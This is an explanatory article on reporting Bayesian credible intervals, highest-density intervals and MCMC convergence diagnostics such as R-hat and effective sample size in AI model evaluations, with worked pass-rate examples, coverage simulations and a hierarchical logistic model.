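# Credible intervals and MCMC convergence diagnostics in AI evaluation reports

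## Evaluation scores, Bayesian inference and the reporting proposal

Bayesian statistics uses probability to describe uncertainty about an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a drug. A Bayesian analyst normally reports an estimate with an interval that probably contains the true value. If a computer approximated the answer by random sampling, the analyst also reports some evidence that the approximation worked, usually R-hat and the effective sample size. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) models also publish estimates from limited data. Whether they should adopt the same reporting habits depends on what an evaluation score is and how they compute the uncertainty around it.

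### How a score arises

Evaluators give a model a set of items, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests that it ought to refuse, then grade the responses and average the grades into a score. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), describes automated evaluations as repeatable tests that score individual items without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the grader. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, each model makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, except for one model that covers only 99. Each attempt earns between 0 and 1. The mean of the five attempts is the task's score, and the mean of the task scores is the model's score. A model that solves a task on four of its five attempts scores 0.8 on that task.

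The result describes 500 graded attempts, but most readers want to know how the model will do next time, or on other work of the same kind. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second pass through the same tasks would give a slightly different score, as would a different hundred tasks. The score is therefore an estimate of something unobserved, which can be defined in several ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. A score may estimate either one. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) goes further and treats the thing measured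 as a latent variable, a property that nobody observes directly and that produces the responses.

An evaluation score can be a rough estimate. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares the reasoning of language models with that of people, has 37 questions and a comparison group of five humans. Its best estimate places GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is the 86th percentile. The small numbers of questions and people contributed about equally to that uncertainty, and the model's variation from run to run contributed less. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that an accuracy figure alone doesn't show how reliable it is.

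### Prior, likelihood and posterior

For the task that a model solved on four of five attempts, we can treat each attempt as the toss of a bent coin whose unknown chance of landing heads is the model's pass rate on the task. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the pass rate can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

The analysis starts from a *prior*, the probability of each value before seeing the data. Here each value has a prior of one third. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if a given value were the true one. The *posterior* is the probability of each value after seeing the data. It equals the value's prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all three values.

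| Pass rate | Prior | Likelihood of 4 successes in 5 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.137 | 0.72 |

The prior matters when data are scarce. An evaluator who had watched earlier models fail at such tasks might start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the same five attempts, the value 0.8 would then have a posterior probability of 0.45 instead of 0.72, and 0.5 would be the most probable value. After 40 successes in 50 attempts, even this evaluator would give 0.8 a probability above 99.9%.

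In a real analysis, the pass rate, θ, can take any value between 0 and 1. If the prior is flat, the posterior after four successes in five attempts is the curve 30θ⁴(1 − θ). The factor of 30 makes the area under the curve equal to 1. A *credible interval* is a range that contains a stated share of that area, commonly 95%. The *highest-density interval* (HDI) is the narrowest such range when the curve has one peak. The *equal-tailed interval* leaves the same probability on each side.

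The *confidence interval* of conventional, or frequentist, statistics means instead that the procedure used to compute it covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. Many readers miss the difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics tool for AI evaluation, adopts frequentist methods but acknowledges that Bayesian statements are closer to what practitioners already mistakenly take confidence intervals to mean.

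### What MCMC does

The table needed one sum and the curve one easy integral. A single pass rate with a convenient prior requires no simulation, but the calculation gets harder as the statistical model grows. An analyst of a 100-task benchmark might use a hierarchical model, in which every task has its own pass rate and all the pass rates come from a shared distribution with an unknown centre and spread. That makes 102 unknowns, so the total the analyst must divide by becomes an integral in 102 dimensions. *Bayesian statistics and modelling* (van de Schoot, Depaoli and colleagues, 2021) explains that analysts can generally write down the posterior only up to an unknown constant. The paper names this obstacle as the main practical reason many scientists once gave up Bayesian statistics for frequentist methods.

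Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets round the obstacle because it never needs the constant. One simple version works as follows on the three-value example:

1. Start at any value, say 0.8.
2. Pick one of the other two values at random as a proposal, say 0.5.
3. Compare the two entries in the "prior × likelihood" column. If the proposal's entry is larger, move there. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio, here 0.052/0.137, or 0.38; otherwise stay put and record 0.8 a second time.
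4. Repeat many thousands of times.

In the long run, the recorded values settle into the posterior proportions of 1%, 27% and 72%, without the calculation ever using the sum of the column. With a continuous pass rate, the same idea yields a long list of values, or *draws*. The share of draws above 0.5 estimates the probability that the pass rate exceeds 0.5, and the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of draws are the endpoints of a 95% equal-tailed interval.

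"Markov chain" means that each draw depends on the one before, and "Monte Carlo" refers to the use of random draws for estimation. The dependence causes two problems. First, a chain may still be far from the region of high posterior probability, or stuck in one part of it. Analysts therefore discard the early draws as warm-up, run several chains and compare them with R-hat, which is near 1 when the chains agree. Second, successive draws in a slow-moving chain are similar, so 10,000 draws may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. The equivalent number of independent draws is the *chain effective sample size*, or chain ESS.

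### Two layers of sampling

An evaluator who uses MCMC samples twice. They first collect the tested model's answers as data, then use those fixed data to compute draws from the posterior distribution.

In the example with five attempts, taking more draws from the posterior would not reduce the uncertainty about the success rate. Under the flat prior, the posterior has a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.16. An analyst who estimated that mean from 100 independent draws would typically miss it by about 0.016, and one who took a million draws would miss it by about 0.00016. The standard deviation would still be 0.16, because the data would still be five attempts. To bring it down to about 0.018, the evaluator would need something like 400 successes in 500 attempts at that task.

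People use "samples" and "runs" for both evaluation data and MCMC output, which makes the two easy to confuse. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses "run" for a single attempt at a task, while statisticians speak of running a chain. "Effective sample size" (ESS) is more confusing still, because an evaluator with five attempts can truthfully report a chain ESS of 10,000, and a reader could easily take that for the size of the test. A separate quantity, the *data effective sample size* (data ESS), is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the clustered results. Five attempts at one task resemble each other more than attempts at five different tasks do, so for generalized accuracy, 500 attempts at 100 tasks usually carry less information than 500 independent observations.

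Good diagnostics also do not show that a test measures the right thing. *A two-dimensional party-position panel from text and expert data*, a political-science study, reports an R-hat below 1.01 and a chain ESS above 400 for all 35,258 monitored parameters in its model. It adds that these checks concern "the reliability of posterior computation rather than construct validity". The same caveat would apply to a benchmark with a wrong answer key.

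### Kruschke's reporting guidelines

*Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (2021), by the psychologist John Kruschke, gives the fullest statement of what a Bayesian report should contain. It lists six steps: explain the model, report the computation, describe the posterior, state any decisions and their criteria, test the sensitivity to the prior, and make the analysis reproducible. The list draws on earlier ones, including the checklist in *Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics* (2017). The EQUATOR Network includes Kruschke's guidelines in its library of reporting guidelines for health research.

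He wants analysts to state the prior distribution, justify it, and show how the results change under other reasonable priors. The sceptical evaluator above supplied a small example of this last step, the sensitivity analysis. He also asks analysts to report a central value, the limits of a credible interval, the probability the interval contains, and whether it is an HDI or an equal-tailed interval. He does not insist on the HDI, because the two kinds are usually similar unless the posterior is highly skewed or has several separated peaks.

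On computation, he asks for both evidence of convergence, such as R-hat, and the chain ESS for every parameter and derived value, because each has its own. The main text may summarise them and leave the details to a supplement. He recommends a chain ESS of at least 10,000 for reasonably stable HDI limits and accepts less for equal-tailed ones. He also notes that the name could confuse readers, since the ESS "has nothing to do with the number of points in the data", and that "effective MCMC length" might have been clearer. If the analyst did not use MCMC, convergence statistics are irrelevant, but the report should mention any approximation the other method involves. The developers of ArviZ, a software library for Bayesian analysis, keep most of this advice in their own guide, *Presentation of Results*. For methods other than MCMC, they suggest checking the inference on simulated data.

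Kruschke wrote the guidelines because published practice was poor. He cites an extensive review by van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues, *A Systematic Review of Bayesian Articles in Psychology*. By his account, 55.6% of 99 applied articles in the review did not report the numerical settings of the prior, 56.6% did not report checking for convergence, and 87.9% did no sensitivity analysis. The review's text gives similar results for a larger group of 167 empirical articles. The reviewers found nothing about convergence in 43.1% of these, and another 23.4% referred to it only indirectly, for example by mentioning thousands of iterations. Only 27 of the 167 reported a sensitivity analysis.

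Reporting in medicine was no better in the other surveys that Kruschke collects. Among 34 articles comparing several treatments at once, 35.3% reported convergence measures. Among 11 meta-analyses of single-patient trials, three mentioned convergence diagnostics and none mentioned the effective sample size. More recently, *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* found that 72.9% of 37 articles gave a standard deviation or credible interval and 29.7% gave a sensitivity analysis.

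These surveys measure only what authors wrote down. Some may have checked their chains without reporting it, so readers cannot infer from the figures how many published results rest on failed computations. But failures do occur, and disclosure lets readers see them. *Continuous aerobic exercise and atherosclerosis-related vascular indices in overweight and obese adults*, a meta-analysis, reports an R-hat of 1.006 for the average effect on one outcome, but 2.06 and 2.58 for the two parameters that describe how much results vary within and between studies. The chain ESS for those two parameters is 90 and 49. A reader who sees these values knows to distrust the estimates of variation and to ask how much the problem affects the interval for the average effect.

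### The proposal in three parts

Carried over to AI evaluation, the advice becomes a proposal that reports of capability and safety tests should meet the same standard. It contains three claims:

1. Evaluators should report an HDI for each estimate.
2. They should report effective sample sizes.
3. They should report R-hat.

The two claims are independent. An evaluator can compute an HDI for a single pass rate from a formula, without running any chains, so there is no R-hat or chain ESS to report. Someone who prefers equal-tailed intervals can reject the first claim but should still report both diagnostics if they used MCMC. The second claim is also ambiguous, because "ESS" can refer to the chains or to the data. The data ESS concerns the amount of evidence, so the argument for reporting it would apply even to an evaluator who doesn't use Bayesian methods. R-hat and the chain ESS detect different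 faults, since chains can agree with one another and still be too short to estimate an interval's limits precisely.

AI researchers already use parts of the package. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) ranks language models with 95% credible intervals and lets models share a rank when their intervals overlap. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) required its fits to pass checks that included R-hat and the chain ESS. It dropped one of its 100 simulated replications because that replication still failed after a retry.

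The three claims are also narrower than the guidelines they are based on. They leave out the prior and the sensitivity analysis. Yet the sensitivity analysis was the item most often missing from the 99 articles, and changing the prior in the five-attempt example changed which pass rate looked most probable.

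## Credible intervals and highest-density intervals for a pass rate

Under the first part of the proposal, evaluators would report an HDI for each estimate. A single pass rate is the easiest example because the whole calculation fits on a page. Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts at one dangerous task, such as breaking into a test server, and fails every time. Its pass rate may still be above zero. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average would fail 20 times in a row about half the time. The evaluator therefore wants an interval that shows how high the pass rate could be, but the standard methods give different intervals.

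### Definitions

Let n be the number of attempts, y the number of successes and θ the pass rate. In these terms, a 95% confidence interval comes from a rule that assigns limits L(y) and U(y) to every possible y and satisfies, for every θ:

P( L(y) ≤ θ ≤ U(y) | θ ) ≥ 0.95

Here θ is fixed and y varies from study to study. Many popular rules satisfy the condition only approximately.

A 95% credible interval satisfies a different condition:

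P( L ≤ θ ≤ U | y ) = 0.95

Now y is fixed at what the evaluator saw, and θ varies according to the posterior.

Many intervals contain 95% of the same posterior's probability, so the analyst needs a convention for choosing one. The equal-tailed interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. The highest-density interval (HDI) contains the values of θ with the highest posterior density, taking just enough of them to hold 95% of the probability. For the central value, Kruschke pairs the HDI with the mode (the highest point of the curve) and the equal-tailed interval with the median.

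### The Beta posterior

If the attempts are independent and share one pass rate, the probability of y successes is proportional to θ^y (1 − θ)^(n − y). The usual prior is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), with a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Setting a = b = 1 makes it flat. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents:

θ^(a + y − 1) (1 − θ)^(b + n − y − 1)

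This is another Beta curve, so the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y). Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* when the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior. Four successes in five attempts with a flat prior give Beta(5, 2), which is the curve 30θ⁴(1 − θ) from the previous section.

When a and b are whole numbers, a Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as starting from a flat prior and adding a − 1 imaginary successes and b − 1 imaginary failures.

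For 0 successes in 20 attempts, the flat prior gives a Beta(1, 21) posterior, with density 21(1 − θ)²⁰. The probability that the pass rate exceeds x is (1 − x)²¹, and every Bayesian limit below comes from that expression. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which every attempt succeeds. The posterior mean there is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches but never reaches one as n grows. By symmetry, the mean after 20 failures is 1/22, or 0.045. The median is 0.032 and the mode is 0, so the central value depends on which of the three is reported.

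### Zero successes in 20 attempts

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | [0, 0] |
| HDI, flat prior | [0, 0.133] |
| Equal-tailed interval, flat prior | [0.001, 0.161] |
| Wilson score interval | [0, 0.161] |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") interval | [0, 0.168] |

The normal approximation gives the interval s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed share. When s = 0, the square root is zero and the interval has no width. A reader who took "0% ± 0%" at face value would conclude that success is impossible.

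The bootstrap fails in the same way. It resamples the observed results many times and measures how the average varies, but resampling 20 failures produces only failures. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, notes that bootstrap and Student's *t* intervals both collapse to [0, 0] on an all-zero sample. Such an interval contains the true value only if that value is exactly zero. The paper therefore treats a standard error of zero as a fact about the sample, not as proof that the population has no variance.

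The two credible intervals use the same posterior and differ only in how they divide the excluded 5% between the tails. The density is highest at zero and falls from there, so the HDI starts at zero and leaves the full 5% above its upper limit. Solving (1 − x)²¹ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 0.133. The equal-tailed interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so it runs from 0.0012 to 0.161. The HDI describes this posterior better because the equal-tailed interval excludes zero, even though twenty failures are no evidence against a pass rate of zero.

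The Clopper–Pearson interval is a confidence interval that contains every pass rate an exact test would not reject. Its upper limit is the pass rate at which 20 straight failures would have a probability of 2.5%, so (1 − x)²⁰ = 0.025 and x = 0.168. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as the credible interval with the uniform prior removed. In this example, removing the prior takes away one imaginary failure, which reduces the exponent from 21 in the Bayesian formula to 20.

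The Wilson interval contains the pass rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. It computes the standard error from each candidate pass rate instead of from the data, so it doesn't shrink to zero width. Its upper limit is 3.84/23.84, which matches the equal-tailed limit to three decimals by coincidence.

Most of the gap between 0.133 and 0.168 comes from how the intervals split the 5% between the tails, rather than from the difference between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. A one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which like the HDI leaves the whole 5% above the limit, is 0.139, close to the HDI's 0.133. Two laboratories with identical data could publish upper limits of 13% and 17%, and a reader could not reconcile them unless each laboratory named its interval.

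### Two hard cases for the HDI

The HDI depends on the scale. Analysts often model a pass rate through its log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which ranges from minus to plus infinity. Changing the scale keeps the probability of every event the same but changes the density, which is probability per unit of the scale. The log-odds scale stretches the region near θ = 0 without limit, so the density there is low. On this scale, the posterior density after 20 failures is proportional to θ(1 − θ)²¹, which peaks at θ = 1/22 instead of at zero.

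The HDI computed on the log-odds scale is −6.23 to −1.39, which converts to pass rates of 0.002 to 0.199. The HDI computed directly on the pass rate was 0 to 0.133, with the same data, prior and posterior. The equal-tailed interval is the same either way, because the 97.5th percentile of the log-odds converts to the 97.5th percentile of the pass rate. *Reporting Guidelines*, a guide for the statistical software package bayestestR, recommends HDIs in general but says that equal-tailed intervals may suit this kind of conversion better. An evaluator who reports an HDI for a pass rate should compute it on the probability scale and say so.

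The second difficulty arises when the posterior has two peaks. An evaluator might think the model either knows a certain hacking technique, with a pass rate around 0.9, or does not, with a pass rate around 0.1. An equal mixture of Beta(18, 2) and Beta(2, 18) expresses that belief. After one success in two attempts, the posterior is an equal mixture of Beta(19, 3) and Beta(3, 19). The 95% HDI consists of two intervals, 0.018 to 0.277 and 0.723 to 0.982. The 95% equal-tailed interval runs from 0.040 to 0.960 and includes 0.5, where the posterior density is almost zero.

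The split HDI describes the evaluator's uncertainty more faithfully, but it doesn't fit a table with one column for the lower limit and one for the upper. Software that returns a single interval would hide the gap. A plot of the posterior would serve the reader better than either kind of interval. Split HDIs should be rare for simple pass rates, because a Beta posterior has only one peak when both its parameters are above 1.

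### How much the prior matters

The same 20 failures lead to quite different limits under different priors:

| Prior | Posterior | 95% HDI | 95% equal-tailed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | Beta(1, 21) | [0, 0.133] | [0.001, 0.161] |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 20.5) | [0, 0.090] | [0.000, 0.117] |
| Beta(1, 19) | Beta(1, 39) | [0, 0.074] | [0.001, 0.090] |
| Beta(2, 2) | Beta(2, 22) | [0.002, 0.191] | [0.011, 0.220] |

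The Beta(1, 19) prior has a mean of 0.05 and might represent the beliefs of an evaluator who has seen similar models fail at similar tasks. It lowers the upper limit of the HDI from 0.133 to 0.074. In effect, it adds 18 imaginary failures to the 20 real ones, so almost half of the apparent evidence comes from the prior. Before the model makes any attempts, this prior already puts 95% of its probability on pass rates below 0.146.

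That may be reasonable if the earlier models were comparable. But a developer who wants to show that a model is safe has an incentive to choose a prior that favours low pass rates, and a reader who sees only "95% HDI: 0 to 7.4%" cannot tell how much the prior affected the result. Printing the flat-prior interval beside it would show this. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* calls for a sensitivity analysis only where feasible, but one is always feasible for a single pass rate, since each extra row of the table takes one line of code.

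The interval still depends on which "uninformative" prior the analyst chooses. The flat prior and the Jeffreys prior both qualify, but their HDIs end at 13% and 9%, respectively. The Jeffreys prior has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the scale used for θ. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it as a neutral benchmark because its credible intervals have roughly correct coverage even in moderate samples. The paper also shows that highest-density intervals for *future* counts can have less than their stated coverage when the Beta prior is extreme.

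More data would remove most of the difference that the choice of prior makes. After 200 straight failures, the HDI ends at 1.5% under the flat prior and 1.4% under Beta(1, 19).

### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues used simulated evaluations with known true pass rates to test whether credible intervals also have good frequentist coverage, meaning that 95% intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated evaluations. They criticize the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is accurate only in large samples. Many current benchmarks are small or are divided into small categories. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 research-level mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

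The basic experiment used 100 true pass rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, it generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. It then computed intervals for the resulting 80,000 datasets at 100 levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true pass rate. The credible intervals were mainly equal-tailed.

The normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples, but all methods came close to it as the samples grew. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals did well at every sample size. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true value often enough but were wider than necessary. Wilson or Bayesian intervals are recommended.

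The normal approximation does so badly because its interval has zero width, and so misses the true pass rate, whenever a model passes all N items or fails all of them. When true pass rates are uniformly distributed, the chance of this is 2/(N + 1), which is 50% for 3 items, 18% for 10, 6.5% for 30 and 2% for 100. Including misses from other outcomes, the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval in this design is about 50% for 3 items and 77% for 10. The lower limit can also be negative, as it is with one, two or three successes on 20 items. Bowyer and colleagues show impossible limits in real results from a 20-question test in which models had to type out strings with 26 single-letter tools.

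The Bayesian intervals' success in the basic experiment is weak evidence for them, because the true pass rates came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. When the two match, a 95% credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to have 95% average coverage. Tests with a wrong prior are more informative. Bowyer and colleagues also drew true pass rates from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100) while keeping the flat prior in the analysis. The credible intervals became too wide in small samples, but this problem faded fairly quickly with more data. Tests at fixed pass rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 datasets each, gave similar results. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) describes the general pattern for a prior centred on 0.5, in which coverage depends on the sample size, the true value and the distance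 between the true value and 0.5.

None of those fixed values is close to the pass rate of the very rare behaviours that some safety evaluations look for. Suppose the true pass rate is 1 in 2,000. In 99% of studies with 20 attempts, the model never succeeds, and the flat-prior equal-tailed interval starts at 0.0012, above the true rate. If the model does succeed, the interval starts even higher, so its coverage is zero. The HDI, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals all contain the true rate in 99% of studies. The equal-tailed interval's good average coverage over uniformly distributed pass rates hides this failure, which is the best practical argument for preferring an HDI when a model never succeeds.

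Later simulations support the advice against the normal approximation and the bootstrap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested 12 pass rates from 0.02 to 0.98 and chose the Wilson interval for pass/fail data with 15 to 100 items. Its bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost every setting. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) ran a similar comparison with 10 to 250 observations and true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95. It proposes adding pseudo-counts to the data to correct the bootstrap's low coverage in small samples with high proportions, which works much like a Beta prior.

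The studies disagree more about complicated designs. Bowyer and colleagues found that only their Bayesian methods kept the stated coverage in small samples when items came in clusters or when two models answered the same items. For the two-model case, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that Bonett and Price's frequentist interval had better worst-case coverage, and reported that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. For a single pass rate, the evidence does not favour Bayesian methods as a class over frequentist ones, and a Wilson interval is a sound way to report the sampling uncertainty.

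Bowyer and colleagues make a good case for Bayesian methods with more complex scores. The F1 score, for example, combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and they knew of no readily available frequentist interval for it besides the bootstrap. A Bayesian can draw values from the posterior for the four possible outcomes, calculate F1 for each draw and read off the percentiles. These intervals had coverage close to the stated level, while the bootstrap's coverage fell short. Bowyer and colleagues also repeated the experiment with HDIs to check that the result did not depend on the type of interval.

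### Graded answers and the *Don't Pass@k* results

Many evaluations grade answers as wrong, partly right or right, and have the model attempt each item several times. *Don't Pass@k* extends the Beta calculation to these evaluations. It criticizes Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because it produces unstable rankings when attempts are few.

The Dirichlet distribution generalises the Beta from two outcomes to any number. A flat prior starts with a count of one in every category, and the posterior adds the observed counts. If a model's five attempts at an item include one wrong, one partly right and three right answers, the posterior is Dirichlet(2, 2, 4). The evaluator chooses a weight for each category, say 0, 0.5 and 1, and averages the weighted sum of the probabilities over the items.

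The paper gives exact formulas for the posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ of that average. In the pass/fail case, with M items, N attempts at each and sᵢ successes on item i, they reduce to:

pᵢ = (sᵢ + 1)/(N + 2)

μ = (1 + N × accuracy)/(N + 2)

σ² = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (M²(N + 3))

Since μ rises in a straight line with accuracy, it always ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores.

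The experiments used 20 models and four sets of competition mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. Each model made 80 attempts at every problem, and the ranking from all 80 served as the reference. With only 10 attempts per problem, the Bayesian ranking had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the reference on all four sets. In a comparison of 11 models, the Bayesian ranking matched the reference order and stayed there after an average of 44 attempts on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, compared with about 70 and 49 for the Pass@k rankings.

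These gains come from dropping Pass@k, not from Bayesian inference, because the plain average produces identical rankings. The reference ranking also gives the Bayesian method an advantage, since it is that method's ranking at 80 attempts. The paper partly addresses this with simulated models whose true order is known, where the average also beat Pass@k.

The posterior adds a measure of uncertainty. If models share a rank when their intervals cannot separate them, the 20 models occupy only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the other two benchmarks. In the simulation, two models with true accuracies of 0.608 and 0.621 came out in the right order only 84% of the time after 80 attempts at each of 30 items. Raising that to about 95% took 199 attempts per item.

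The flat prior can mislead when each item has few attempts, even though it looks harmless here. Suppose a model attempts 20 different dangerous tasks once each and fails them all. Each task's posterior is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third, so μ = 0.33 and σ = 0.053. An approximate 95% interval for the model's average pass rate is then 0.23 to 0.44, although it never succeeded. Treating the 20 results as attempts that share one pass rate gave an HDI of 0 to 0.133. The intervals differ because 20 separate flat priors together imply a strong prior belief that the average pass rate is near one half. Rankings are unaffected, and with 80 attempts per item the distortion shrinks to about 0.01. But in a safety report with few attempts per item, this μ would be badly misleading, and a statistical model that pools information across items would be a better choice.

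*Don't Pass@k* also tests informative priors, using results from an older version of a model as a prior for the new one. In simulations with eight artificial models, a few old attempts per item improved the early rankings. With 16 old attempts per item, the prior helped early but became a disadvantage as new data accumulated, because it still outweighed some of the evidence about the new version.

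### Why R-hat does not apply

A computer can calculate the interval limits of a Beta(1, 21) distribution directly, without MCMC sampling, so there are no chains for R-hat to compare. The Dirichlet formulas in *Don't Pass@k* don't need Monte Carlo sampling either. Kruschke treats a fully conjugate analysis as an exact calculation, so the report has no approximation to disclose.

Some extensions use random draws without MCMC. To compare two models, Bowyer and colleagues take 2,000 independent draws from each Beta posterior and subtract them. For clustered items, and for two models tested on the same items, they use importance sampling, which draws 10,000 values from the prior and weights each by how probable it makes the data. Neither procedure produces a chain, so R-hat still does not apply. Importance sampling can become unreliable, however, as the data accumulate and the posterior narrows.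 Fewer draws from the prior then land where the posterior is concentrated, and a few may carry nearly all the weight. This may be why the two-model method deteriorated in larger samples. An evaluator who uses it should report how evenly the weights are spread, since R-hat would not reveal this problem.

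## Intervals for evaluations with many items and repeated attempts

The evaluator usually cares about more than the particular items in a benchmark. Even with hundreds of items, their pass rates differ, so the same scores give a wider interval for performance on the kind of task the benchmark contains than for performance on the benchmark itself.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Suppose a model makes K attempts at each of n items, and its pass rate on item i is θᵢ. The two quantities that Keller and colleagues distinguish are then:

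benchmark accuracy = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)/n

generalized accuracy = the mean of θ over the whole population of similar items

The average score estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The interval for benchmark accuracy accounts only for random variation between attempts, while the interval for generalized accuracy also accounts for variation from sampling new items.

Let W be the average of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ), which measures how much results vary between attempts at the same item. Let B be the variance of the pass rates between items. If the items are an independent random sample, the average score has these variances:

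for benchmark accuracy: W/(nK)

for generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nK)

Take 100 items whose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The 95% intervals are then roughly the average score plus or minus:

| Attempts per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.058 |

More attempts per item can shrink the benchmark interval almost to zero, but only new items can bring the generalized interval below 0.057. An evaluator who treated five attempts at each item as 500 independent coin tosses would get an interval of 0.044, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy.

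Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study, compares methods for calculating intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest interval, based on the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, was much too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated attempts narrowed it, and a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of hierarchical model, narrowed it further. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

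Generalized accuracy is usually the more relevant quantity for safety, since attackers are unlikely to use the benchmark's own items. But its interval assumes that the items resemble a random sample from some population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit and describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. If the benchmark's items are unusually easy, the interval will be centred too high, and no formula based on the scores alone can detect the error.

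### What repeated attempts can and cannot reduce

An evaluator with a limited budget can use the split between B and W to decide whether to spend it on more items or more attempts per item. In Miller's version of the evenly spread example, going from one attempt per item to two cuts the variance for generalized accuracy by a third. Four attempts cut it by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

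With pass/fail grading, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is generalized accuracy, so at a given p, a task with more of one has less of the other. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more between table questions. To narrow the interval for generalized accuracy, an evaluator should therefore favour new items for the tables, while repeated attempts help relatively more for the logic questions.

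Agents can be an extreme case. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from three developers on 15 simulated phone apps, varying each task's data, visual theme and starting screen. The agent failed every attempt in about 68% of the resulting configurations and passed every attempt in about 32%. W is close to zero in such data, so another attempt at the same configuration adds almost no information.

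With one attempt per item, the evaluator can still compute a valid interval for generalized accuracy, because the spread of the results already includes variation between items and between attempts. Separating the two requires repeated attempts, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks graded by language models, uses three runs. It also accounts for graders that favour particular systems, a source of error that shrinks only with more graders, not more items.

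### A hierarchical logistic model

The formulas above treat the item pass rates as unrelated numbers. A hierarchical model adds an assumption about how they are distributed. A simple version for one AI model has five lines:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(K, θᵢ)

logit(θᵢ) = μ + ηᵢ

ηᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ)

μ ~ Normal(0, 1.5)

σ ~ HalfNormal(1)

In the first line, yᵢ is the number of successes on item i in K independent attempts, each with pass rate θᵢ. The second line converts the pass rate to log-odds and splits it into a general level μ and an item effect ηᵢ, which is positive for easy items. The third gives the item effects a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. The last two lines are the priors for μ and σ, where HalfNormal means a normal distribution restricted to positive values.

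The third line produces *partial pooling*, in which each item's estimate draws on the results for the other items. If σ were zero, the data would be completely pooled and every item would have the same pass rate, whereas if σ were very large, each item's estimate would depend almost entirely on its own results. The data determine where the estimates fall between these extremes.

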